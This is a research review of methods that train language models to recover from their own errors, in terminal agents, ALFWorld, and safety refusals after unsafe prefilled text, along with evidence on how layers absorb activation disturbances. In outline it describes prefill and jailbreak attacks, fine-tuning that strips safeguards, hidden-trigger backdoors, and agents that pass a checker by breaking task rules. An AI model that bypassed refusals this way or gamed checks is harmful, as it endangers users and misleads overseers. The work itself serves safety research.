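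*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) shows that a student's mistakes can be useful for training even if nobody continues from them. Chen and Yuille stop at each state in an expert's run, ask the student for its next action and train it to prefer the expert's action to its own likely mistake, without showing it what would have happened next. On a test with simulated retail customers, success rose from 21.7% after plain imitation to 41.4%. Some of their rewritten histories include an error and its correction, so the training data does contain some examples of recovery. But a large gain from training on a student's mistakes does not by itself show that the student has learned to recover.

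### Restarting from failed attempts

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, start from real failed attempts. Their student model, Qwen3.5-9B, carries out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. At the end of each attempt, they save a snapshot of the virtual machine before an automatic checker runs, so that the checker cannot alter the saved state. If the attempt failed, they restore the snapshot and give it to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with the attempt's history.

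The researchers told this teacher that the attempt had failed, but not which tests it had failed. They instructed it to inspect what the student left behind, work out what went wrong, and then repair or discard the earlier work. After filtering, about 10,000 successful recoveries remained. The researchers fine-tuned on 6,000 of these, computing the loss only on the teacher's tokens, and used the tasks from the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

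*ReTerm* uses a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same task and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO starts every attempt from the original task, but *ReTerm* also saves some of the current model's failures and starts new groups of attempts from them. Each update uses eight groups of ordinary attempts and two groups of recovery attempts. The failures come from a queue that favours recent ones, because the model's typical mistakes change as it improves.

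On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model solved 20.2% of tasks, and the fine-tuned model solved 25.8%. Training with standard GRPO raised this to 28.0%, and training with the recovery version raised it to 34.8%. The gain from fine-tuning does not show that training on recovery was what helped, because any 6,000 good examples from a much stronger teacher might have done the same. Xie and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same number of teacher runs from clean starts.

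The comparison between the two kinds of reinforcement learning is more informative because neither uses the teacher, but its result has another possible explanation. A failed attempt often contains useful partial work, so restarting from it may let the model solve, and be rewarded for, tasks it could not finish from the beginning. The benchmark also has only 89 tasks, so 6.8 points is about six tasks.

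In one of their examples, the task was to start a virtual machine that accepts connections on port 2222, but an earlier attempt had left a process running that occupied the port. The model trained with standard GRPO tried other settings several times and kept getting the same error. The model trained on recovery looked up which process was using the port, stopped it and restarted the machine successfully.

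The recovery-trained model corrected itself more often than the other models across five types of error, according to an AI judge whose labels the researchers then checked by hand. But it recovered from at most 32% of errors of each type except misused commands. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that doesn't involve a terminal, also rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from better general reasoning, though checking its own work could help the model in both settings.

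Xie and colleagues argue that errors should come from the student model because invented errors may differ from the ones it makes. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) instead inserted tool failures, such as timeouts and malformed replies, into recorded runs. With Gemma 3 12B, the system recovered from 89.7% of failures, against 32.8% for an agent trained only on successful runs. The system also looked up similar failures in a stored list at run time. Without the list, recovery fell to 61.4%, so about half of the difference depended on it. GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the remaining gain may partly reflect learning to produce recoveries that GPT-5 grades highly.

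### One wrong action and the turns after it

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, measured recovery most directly. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to do things such as heat an egg. A planning program can calculate L(s), the smallest number of actions needed to finish the task from state s. They define a pivotal mistake as an action after which

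L(sₜ₊₁) > L(sₜ)

so that the agent is further from the goal than before, or can no longer reach it. Three Qwen3 models failed 262 tasks between them, and 155 of the failed runs contained such a mistake. The first one typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30.

Seventy-two of Qwen3-8B's failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. When the researchers replayed these runs from the first such mistake, the model succeeded in 8% of replays. The success rate rose to 59% when they replaced the mistake with the correct action, and to 58% when they left the mistake in place but forced the right action on the next two turns. In imitation learning theory, u is small for most of these mistakes, meaning that an expert can recover from them with little loss, but the model does not.

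Standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the tokens the student chooses, did little to change this. Over 120 training steps, the overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The model's typical probability of repeating its original mistake fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. Yet the probability of the right action stayed below 1% in every case, so the model had learned to avoid one wrong action but usually chose another. As Lauffer had noted, the underlying difference between the methods is that distillation scores the student's actions, while handover runs train the student on the expert's.

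A calculation in *PivotOPD* explains the weak signal. Let p be the probability that the student takes the right action, and let w be the score that training assigns to an action. If training samples actions from the student, the average push towards the right action is

p × (w for the right action − average w)

which is close to zero when p is. He, Chang and colleagues therefore have a teacher name the right action after the mistake and pass it as a hint to a frozen copy of the student. The copy writes a response that takes this action, and the student trains on that response without seeing the hint. If the copy chooses the right action with probability q, and the hint makes it much likelier than before, the push is at least

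δ × (q − p)

where δ is a limit on the score of any one action. With p = 0.001, q = 0.9 and δ = 5, this is about 4.5, whereas in the first formula the factor p shrinks the score difference a thousandfold.

The full method also trains the student to avoid the original mistake, and combines both parts with reinforcement learning. The researchers replayed each of the 72 mistakes eight times with each model. The original model recovered in 8.3% of replays, the model with standard distillation in 20.3%, the model trained only to prevent mistakes in 45.8%, and the model trained with the full method in 72.7%. Recovery training added 27 points, but more than half of the improvement came without any practice at recovery, perhaps because a model that chooses better actions in general also chooses better ones after a mistake.

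Those 27 points could partly reflect extra teaching, since recovery training adds examples. In a test with a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, overall success was 73.7% when hints came at and after suspected mistakes, but 62.6% when the researchers gave the same hints at random turns with a matched budget. The placement of the teaching therefore mattered, and the amount alone did not explain the result.

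But better recovery did not necessarily mean many more completed tasks. The smaller student completed 72.5% of ALFWorld tasks with prevention alone, 64.7% with recovery alone and 73.7% with both. At least in ALFWorld, this goes against the idea from Foster and colleagues' constructed example that repairing mistakes may be easier to learn than avoiding them. In a simulated shop, however, one turn of recovery training raised the best validation score by 21.5 points over prevention alone, though the researchers also used validation scores to choose the number of recovery turns.

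*PivotOPD* also improved a different model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, but this is not evidence that recovery training works. The teacher examined only the last action of a failed run, after which the model had no chance to recover, so the researchers trained it only to prevent mistakes.

### Tests that a recovery can pass for the wrong reasons

The agent experiments concern coherence in tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Failed recoveries are therefore easy to discard, but a recovery that passes the check can still be bad. Xie and colleagues had to screen out runs in which the teacher satisfied the checker while breaking an explicit rule of the task. Without that screening, a student could learn to recover by breaking rules. None of these experiments measured honesty or refusal of harmful requests, which researchers have studied separately by having models continue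 from unsafe text.

The mistakes are also text, and each is over before the recovery starts. A wrong command stays in the history, where the model can read it, but unlike a steering vector that stays on, it does not keep disturbing the model's activations from outside. These experiments therefore support training on a model's own failures to improve its performance on long tasks, but they are only indirect evidence that such training would help a model recover from disturbed activations.

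## Training models to return to safe behaviour after an unsafe start

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and most refusals begin in the same few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 330 harmful requests, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has learned from ordinary text already continues a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

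### How deep safety training goes

To find where safety training changes a model, Qi and colleagues needed text that a chat model would not normally write. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards write a harmful answer to each request. They then fed these answers to the chat model and to its base version, and compared the two models' predictions for every next token:

Dₖ = KL( p_chat(· | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) )

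Here x is the request, h is the harmful answer, and KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If Dₖ is near zero, safety training has barely changed what the model does after the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, Dₖ was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

They also tested behaviour, because a small change in probabilities might still be enough to stop a harmful answer. They prefilled the chat model's answer with the opening tokens of a harmful one and let the model continue. It gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests with 5 prefilled tokens and 57% with 40, but to almost none without prefilling.

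The cause resembles the lack of recoveries from mistakes in a good driver's demonstrations. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to commit a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-written harmful answer, so training has few chances to penalise it for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that applies even to the refusals themselves. If the model gives a training token probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to

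1 − p

Training on a refusal pushes up the score of each token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The first token may be unlikely at the start of training, say p = 0.05, so the push is 0.95. Later tokens follow naturally from the first, and at p = 0.99 the push is only 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes the opening. The proof of this effect assumes that p comes close to 1, but the measured probabilities for later tokens were only around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The effect probably explains only part of this pattern.

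### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on the missing states. Each of their safety recovery examples combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The loss covers only the refusal:

L = − log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, so the harmful answer may break off in the middle of a sentence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with four times as many ordinary instructions in each batch. They used the original model's answers as the targets for the ordinary instructions, so that fine-tuning wouldn't make the model less helpful.

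| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request by an optimiser | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General helpfulness fell slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

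Qi and colleagues did not compare recovery examples with the same number of ordinary refusals, so any extra safety training might have produced some of this effect. Lyu and colleagues later made this comparison. When they prefilled 25 unsafe tokens, Llama 2 7B Chat still gave harmful answers in 75% of cases after fine-tuning on ordinary refusals, but in only 4% after fine-tuning on refusals that followed 50 unsafe tokens. The second figure rose to 21% when they prefilled 100 unsafe tokens, so the benefit carried over only partly to openings longer than those used in training.

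Models newer than Llama 2, which came out in 2023, vary widely in how well they recover from an unsafe start. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) prefilled the reasoning of several models with unsafe text. On one set of harmful requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b still gave safe final answers 99% of the time and Gemma 4 8B 97%, but a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so only 54% of the time. Other researchers found in 2026 that all the major open-weight models they tested were vulnerable to prefills, especially those tailored to the model.

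Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to give the same answer with an unsafe opening as without one. Before training, unsafe openings raised Gemma 3 27B's compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points. After training, they did not raise compliance in either Gemma or Llama 3.1 8B.

### RECAP: recovering in the middle of reasoning

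Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives them more chances to go wrong. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small model with weak safety training and had larger models continue from there. One 32B model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%.

Their method, RECAP, makes such flawed reasoning part of reinforcement learning.

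1. For each harmful request, a 7B model with weak safety training writes five pieces of reasoning. A classifier picks an unsafe one, and the researchers keep its first 500 words.
2. For each benign request that merely sounds dangerous, they get reasoning that leans towards refusal from a copy of the 7B model that they have made over-cautious.
3. They prefill half of the safety-related training prompts with this reasoning. In the other half, the model reasons from the beginning. The training set also contains maths problems, which never get a prefill.
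4. The model completes each prompt 16 times. The reward depends only on the final answer, which should be safe for a harmful request, helpful for a benign one and correct for a maths problem.
5. As in GRPO, training favours the completions that score above their group's average. It updates only on tokens after the prefill, which masks the flawed reasoning.

Step 2 prevents the model from earning full reward on the prefills by always refusing, which would work if every prefill were unsafe. The model also gets a question about how to "kill" a Python process, followed by prefilled reasoning that it should refuse, and earns the reward only if it explains how to stop the program.

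The comparison model had the same 5,000 prompts, rewards and learning algorithm but no prefills. These are the results for an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | Original | Without prefills | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
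| Helpful answers to benign requests that sound harmful | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 70.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The gain in the second row is unsurprising, because the test resembles the training. The third row is more informative, because training the model to recover raised safety by 16 points even though the test did not prefill the reasoning. A 14B Qwen model showed a similar gain, from 77.6% to 91.7%. Its helpfulness on benign requests was 96.8% with or without prefills, so RECAP does not always reduce over-refusal, though it did not increase it here. Human raters who judged 250 answers also found RECAP safer, by 92.8% to 82.0%, which makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to score well with an automatic judge.

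Further experiments support the view that the model improved because it practised correcting errors. When Peng and colleagues prefilled safe reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than with no prefills. It could earn the reward by continuing the prefilled reasoning, so it had nothing to correct. Using prefills on every harmful request also worked less well than using them on half, because the model never practised starting safely by itself. Longer prefills helped up to about 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness fell.

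The source of the flawed reasoning mattered less. Peng and colleagues found that a Qwen3 4B model became about equally safe whether its prefills came from a Qwen model or a 1B Llama model, although Xie and colleagues had argued that, for agents, errors should come from the model being trained. Peng and colleagues did not try the model's own unsafe reasoning, which might have worked better.

### AdvChain and adversarial safety alignment

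RECAP lets a model work out its own return to safe behaviour, whereas *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the corrections into the training text. A stronger model inserted a mistake and its correction into each of 1,000 existing pieces of sound reasoning. In the 800 temptation-correction examples, the reasoning drifts towards helping with a harmful request, then identifies the danger and returns to a refusal. In the 200 hesitation-correction examples, it begins to refuse a harmless request, then identifies the mistake and goes on to help.

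The idea came from what Zhu and colleagues call a snowball effect, in which small deviations grow as the model reasons. When GPT-4o rated each step for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, scores rose from below 1.5 to above 4. A rise was inevitable, because the researchers had selected reasoning that began safely and ended in a harmful answer. But the scores rose gradually, which is useful because it leaves several steps at which a model could correct itself.

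AdvChain computes the loss on the whole text, including the temptation. It worked well in a test that inserted a turn towards compliance into safe reasoning. The share of harmful answers from a 7B DeepSeek-distilled model fell from 75% to 9%, compared with 55% after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 flawless examples. However, the test closely resembled AdvChain's training examples. Including mistakes in the loss also looks risky, since Lauffer and colleagues' coding agent lost most of its gain when they trained it on its own mistakes. Perhaps the mistakes do little damage in AdvChain because a correction always follows them, but Zhu and colleagues did not train a version that left the mistakes out of the loss.

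AdvChain largely avoided over-refusal. The original model refused 17% of harmless requests, the AdvChain model 18% and the STAR-1 model 42%. Correcting hesitation may not explain the difference, though. A fifth of AdvChain's examples were helpful answers to benign requests, whereas STAR-1's were refusals of harmful ones, and helpful answers without the corrected hesitation might have worked just as well. Scores on mathematics and coding tests stayed within two points of the original model's.

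Both methods choose the flawed text before training starts. Adversarial safety alignment instead chooses it according to the model's current weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues developed the method after noticing that when they interrupted a refusal at a random point with a short unsafe passage, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B usually continued the passage.

Their method cuts a refusal at 32 random places and adds the same 50 unsafe tokens at each cut. It then gives each of the resulting states s a score,

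Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

where H(s) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the rest of the harmful answer. R(s) is the same average for whichever of four short refusals the model finds most likely. If H is −0.5 and R is −2.0, for example, Φ is 1.5 and the model strongly favours harm. The method picks the state with the highest Φ and trains the model to produce the refusal from there.

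The researchers then tested Llama 2 7B Chat by placing unsafe passages of 25 to 100 tokens inside refusals. A model fine-tuned on ordinary refusals gave harmful answers 77 to 86% of the time. The rate was 18 to 34% after training on unsafe openings alone, and 3 to 6% after adversarial safety alignment. Training on openings alone thus removed most of the harmful answers, although Lyu and colleagues describe its transfer to later passages as poor.

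When the unsafe text came at the very beginning, the new method did no better than training on openings, and with Gemma it did somewhat worse. The main results also do not show how much the search for the worst state contributed, because they include no comparison model trained on unsafe passages at random positions. That training would take less compute and might be nearly as good.

### Have the models learned more than a verbal reflex?

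These models might have learned only to refuse after certain words, which would show up as over-refusal. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), one baseline forced Llama 3.1 8B to start its answers with a fixed refusal sentence. It scored 99% on harmful requests, but refusals of benign requests rose from 10% to 29%. RECAP and AdvChain avoid this increase on most tests. The evidence is weaker for Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, because their test of general helpfulness contained few harmless requests that sound harmful.

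Because every prefill in RECAP's training points the wrong way, a model might learn a subtler reflex, which is to reverse whatever position it finds in its reasoning. The trained model's high scores without prefills show that it does not do this, since it would then reverse its own sound reasoning too. It could still have learned to reverse only text that it recognises as another model's, but it would then be likely to change course as soon as the prefill ends. Peng and colleagues found that only 31% of first self-corrections came in the first quarter of the reasoning after the prefill, and 12% came in the last quarter. When there was no prefill, the trained model also questioned its own reasoning more often, in 74% of answers to disguised harmful requests, against 44% for the comparison model.

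Repeating the disturbance made the model only slightly less safe. Peng and colleagues let it recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far and inserted the same unsafe reasoning again. After three rounds, RECAP's share of safe answers had fallen from 98.7% to 97.4%, while the comparison model's had fallen from 79.2% to 69.7%. However, each round used the same unsafe reasoning, so a model that had already rejected it could read that rejection in later rounds.

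Another test replaced all of the model's reasoning with unsafe text, so the model had to answer at once. RECAP's 8B model still gave safe answers 98% of the time, against 70% for the comparison model. The model had no chance to reflect in its reasoning, so RECAP must also have changed how it answers after unsafe reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar. They used RECAP to train an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When they prefilled its reasoning with unsafe text, its final answers were safe 99.4% of the time, but the model recognised the harm and turned away from it while reasoning in only 57.8% of cases, little more than the original model's 53.4%. In 29% of responses, either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, but not both. Since almost every answer was safe, nearly all of these must have been safe answers after unsafe reasoning. This is consistent with a reward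 that depends only on the answer. It also limits how much RECAP would help an agent, which may act on its reasoning before it reaches a final answer.

Their alternative, SARA, rewards the reasoning as well. For harmful requests, the reward is

R = ½ · R_reasoning · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R_answer

where a classifier gives R_reasoning and R_answer values between 0 and 1, N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. If no sentence does, the first term is zero. SARA raised the share of reasoning that recognised the harm to 75.1%, while the share of safe final answers fell slightly to 97.4%. A reward of this kind may also teach a model to state its concern early because a judge looks for such a sentence, so better-looking reasoning is not certain to be better reasoning.

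The same study found limits to RECAP's transfer. Against an unfamiliar attack that manipulates a model's safety reasoning, RECAP raised the share of safe answers from 16% to 50%, and SARA reached 52%. On one difficult test of over-refusal, helpfulness stayed at 67% after RECAP training but rose to 91% with SARA. Zhou and colleagues were comparing RECAP with their own method and trained both on only 2,000 prompts, so their version may not show RECAP at its best. But tuning alone can't explain why half of the attacks still succeeded. The evidence shows that the models learned more than a simple reflex, and that what they learned carries over to new text, though not reliably to every attack.

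### What survives later fine-tuning

Companies and users often fine-tune a model further, which can weaken its safety training even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues took the original Llama 2 7B Chat and the version trained on recovery examples, fine-tuned both on the same data, and measured how often each gave harmful answers.

| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
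|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |

Recovery training protected well against accidental damage but did little to stop someone determined to remove the safeguards. An attacker can reverse it by training the model to continue harmful answers. Some of the protection may come from the extra refusals alone. Qi and colleagues did not rule this out, because they did not put a model trained on ordinary refusals through the same fine-tuning.

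They had more success with a penalty that limits how much later fine-tuning changes the model's first five output tokens. When the original model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful answers, the penalty cut its rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) tested a related method, which protects safety-related tokens, on training data where harmful content followed a fixed refusal sentence. The rate of harmful answers stayed between 4% and 6% on three tests, compared with 58% to 96% after ordinary fine-tuning. Such constraints are useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but they do not protect an open model, because whoever fine-tunes it can leave them out.

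### Other values, and edited activations

RECAP provides the strongest evidence so far that recovery training can make a model's values more robust. Its comparison model differed only in the prefills, flawed prefills helped while sound ones did harm, and the benefit extended to requests without any prefill. However, these experiments measured only whether the model refused harmful requests and was willing to help with harmless ones, not whether it was honest or loyal to a user's interests.

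Training a model to recover one kind of good behaviour can damage another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its average frustration score fell from 4.5 to 0.5 out of 10, but the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and conversation hardly changed, so those tests did not reveal that its values had become much easier to override.

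Adding a steering vector also differs from prefilling unsafe text because it can distort the activations that the model needs to recognise harm. After a prefill, every layer can still process the harmful request normally.

Gautam and colleagues tried three methods that train a model's internal activations or attention patterns to match those from an undisturbed run. None gave a useful training signal for prefills, and only training on the model's output worked. The three methods probably failed because they compare activations or attention patterns at the tokens both runs share. With a prefill, those are the tokens of the request, which come before the unsafe text and cannot be affected by it, so the activations and attention patterns there already match.

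One result suggests that training with altered activations also gives partial protection against unsafe text. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models while refusal directions are removed from their activations. This cut the average success rate of prefills across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, although the training used no prefills. The experiments with RECAP, AdvChain and adversarial safety alignment disturbed their models only through text, so they did not test whether learning to recover from unsafe text protects against altered activations. A direct test would add the same steering vectors to a RECAP model and its comparison model, and measure how often each still refuses.

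## How layers correct disturbed activations without special training

The layers of an ordinary language model already remove part of many disturbances, although nobody trained them to. Recovery training has to improve on this baseline. The baseline also affects which disturbances are worth training on, since a model learns little from those its layers already cancel.

### Repair after the loss of a part

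The first evidence came from researchers who removed parts of models to find out what each part does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as which sport a named person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer, layer 20 in their examples, then contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and would make such backups unsurprising.

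In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head raises the score of the correct next token by 0.5. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes raised the score.

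Part of this repair is plain arithmetic. Before a model turns its final residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that had been pushing towards the right token usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. With S and S′ for the divisor before and after the removal,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

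If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Without rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so rescaling repaired almost 0.3. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to rescaling. It would not help against a steering vector that lengthens the residual stream, because dividing by the larger scale would shrink every other contribution.

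### Layers that undo the previous layer

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a more active mechanism that also operates when the model is undisturbed. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution pointed partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The models learned the effect during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and began to appear by 21%.

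To test whether a layer reacts to the one before it, researchers multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by different amounts before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to that contribution grew almost in proportion, up to a doubling of the contribution. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the direction of the missing contribution, much as in self-repair.

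A layer's response to a small change Δ in its input is roughly linear. Along certain directions the response is simply λΔ, so the change that remains in the stream after the layer is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

With λ = −1 the layer cancels the change, and with λ = 0.5 it increases the change by 50%. About 3,000 of the 4,096 values of λ were negative, so the next layer counteracts the change at least slightly along most directions. Along the fifty directions most prominent in the previous layer's contribution, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones.

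The next layer could correct a steering vector, leave it alone or reinforce it, depending on the vector's direction. The correction began to weaken when the previous layer's contribution was more than doubled, which may help explain why researchers often need extreme steering strengths, such as the tenfold increase in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. If so, a vector in a direction that the next layer doesn't correct might work at much lower strengths, and the model's built-in correction would offer little protection against it.

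### Plateaus with sharp edges

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, studied the effect of a disturbance after many layers. They predicted that small changes to a real activation in GPT-2 should barely affect the output, but changes towards a meaningful direction should affect it more. They based this on the theory that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. Each active concept then produces faint false signals for others, which the model has to suppress while passing on the real ones to compute reliably.

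Later experiments support the idea of a plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output, with boundaries where they affect it strongly. The regions become better defined as training continues and as models get larger, and prompts with similar meanings tend to share one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder directions and found that these lacked the plateaus around real ones. The stability therefore seems to be specific to activations that text produces.

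Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether meaningful directions receive special treatment. They turned an activation at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and recorded how far they could turn it before the second-to-last layer changed by more than a threshold. The meaningful directions came from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then tried mixtures of two directions. If the plateau breaks at size s₁ for one direction alone and s₂ for the other, they model the breaking point of a mixture with parts x₁ and x₂ as

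(x₁ / s₁)ᵖ + (x₂ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the model responds to mixtures and pure directions in the same way. A higher p means a mixture has to be larger than a pure direction to get past the correction, which the theory predicts if the pure directions represent concepts.

The average p was 2.42 for 318 pairs of meaningful directions and 2.03 to 2.05 for three kinds of control, including random directions. Meaningful directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. The difference is consistent but small. If two directions are equally potent, p = 2.42 means an even mixture has to be only 6% larger than either alone to have the same effect. The direct comparison with random pushes matters more for recovery training. Pushes along the directions for wealth and gender typically moved the later layer's activations further than random pushes did at every angle.

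Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the layers might pull small departures back towards the states that text produces, without distinguishing concepts. On either explanation, a model without special training seems to absorb random noise more easily than a meaningful push of the same size. A model that recovers well from random noise may therefore still be easy to steer.

### Basins around natural activations

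Finlayson and colleagues mapped the region in which natural activations lie by moving around circles. They start from a natural activation x, choose a perpendicular direction u of length 1 and turn x towards u by an angle θ:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. All points on the circle are as long as x, so the layers can treat them differently only because of their direction. At 0° the point is x itself, and at 180° it is the exact opposite. The researchers pass each point through one or more blocks f and measure how much longer it becomes:

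‖f(γ(θ))‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖

The blocks lengthened natural activations moderately and points further round the circle much more, so natural activations lay in a dip in the amount of lengthening. In several layers, the natural activation also sat on a small peak inside this dip.

For comparison, they made three kinds of artificial activations. The first had random directions and natural lengths. The second took each of its numbers from a different natural activation. The third, which was the most realistic, came from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances as natural activations. The first kind fell outside the dip. The other two fell inside it but generally missed the small peak, and many layers shortened them, whereas natural activations usually get longer from layer to layer.

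This measure alone separated natural activations from the Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Each of these figures comes from the best of the 13 to 15 layers tested in that model. At the last layer tested, the AUROC was close to guesswork, at 0.478 for Qwen and 0.555 for Llama.

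A second measure shows where one basin ends and another begins. The researchers drew a circle through two natural activations and measured how fast the output of several blocks changed as the input moved round it. The blocks squeeze neighbouring points together where the speed is low and pull them apart where it is high. The speed was low around each natural activation and high between them, forming a barrier. Pairs of artificial activations typically had no barrier and shared a single basin. On 128 new pairs, the height of the barrier separated natural from artificial activations with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation.

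These barriers are consistent with the sharp-edged plateaus that Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) describe in *Activation plateaus*. When researchers gradually change one natural activation into another, the activations in later layers change little for most of the way and then switch abruptly.

The evidence for correction is that artificial activations drift towards natural ones in Llama's later layers. Random activations moved into a dip almost at once, while shuffled ones started inside it and eventually reached the small peak where natural activations sit. But this drift may have a simpler explanation. Every layer adds a new vector to the stream, so the artificial part becomes a smaller share of the total even if no layer corrects anything. The change in length also cannot show which natural activation the state has come to resemble.

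### When the nearest basin is the wrong one

Layers can correct a disturbed activation towards a natural state without restoring the model's original choice. The refusal and compliance basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct illustrate this. Finlayson and colleagues found these basins by mapping how the layers stretched the space along the refusal direction at each token of an answer. Many of the maps showed both basins, and the one that held the answer's activations was deeper.

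The researchers made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue by moving only the first token's activation, but the activations of later tokens also fell into the refusal basin.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The maps cover a few requests, and the experiment turned help into refusal, not refusal into harmful help. Changing the first word might also have been enough to produce the later tokens, without any lasting pull from a basin. Once a model has written the opening of a refusal, the text alone makes it likely to continue, as Qi and colleagues found when they prefilled an apology.

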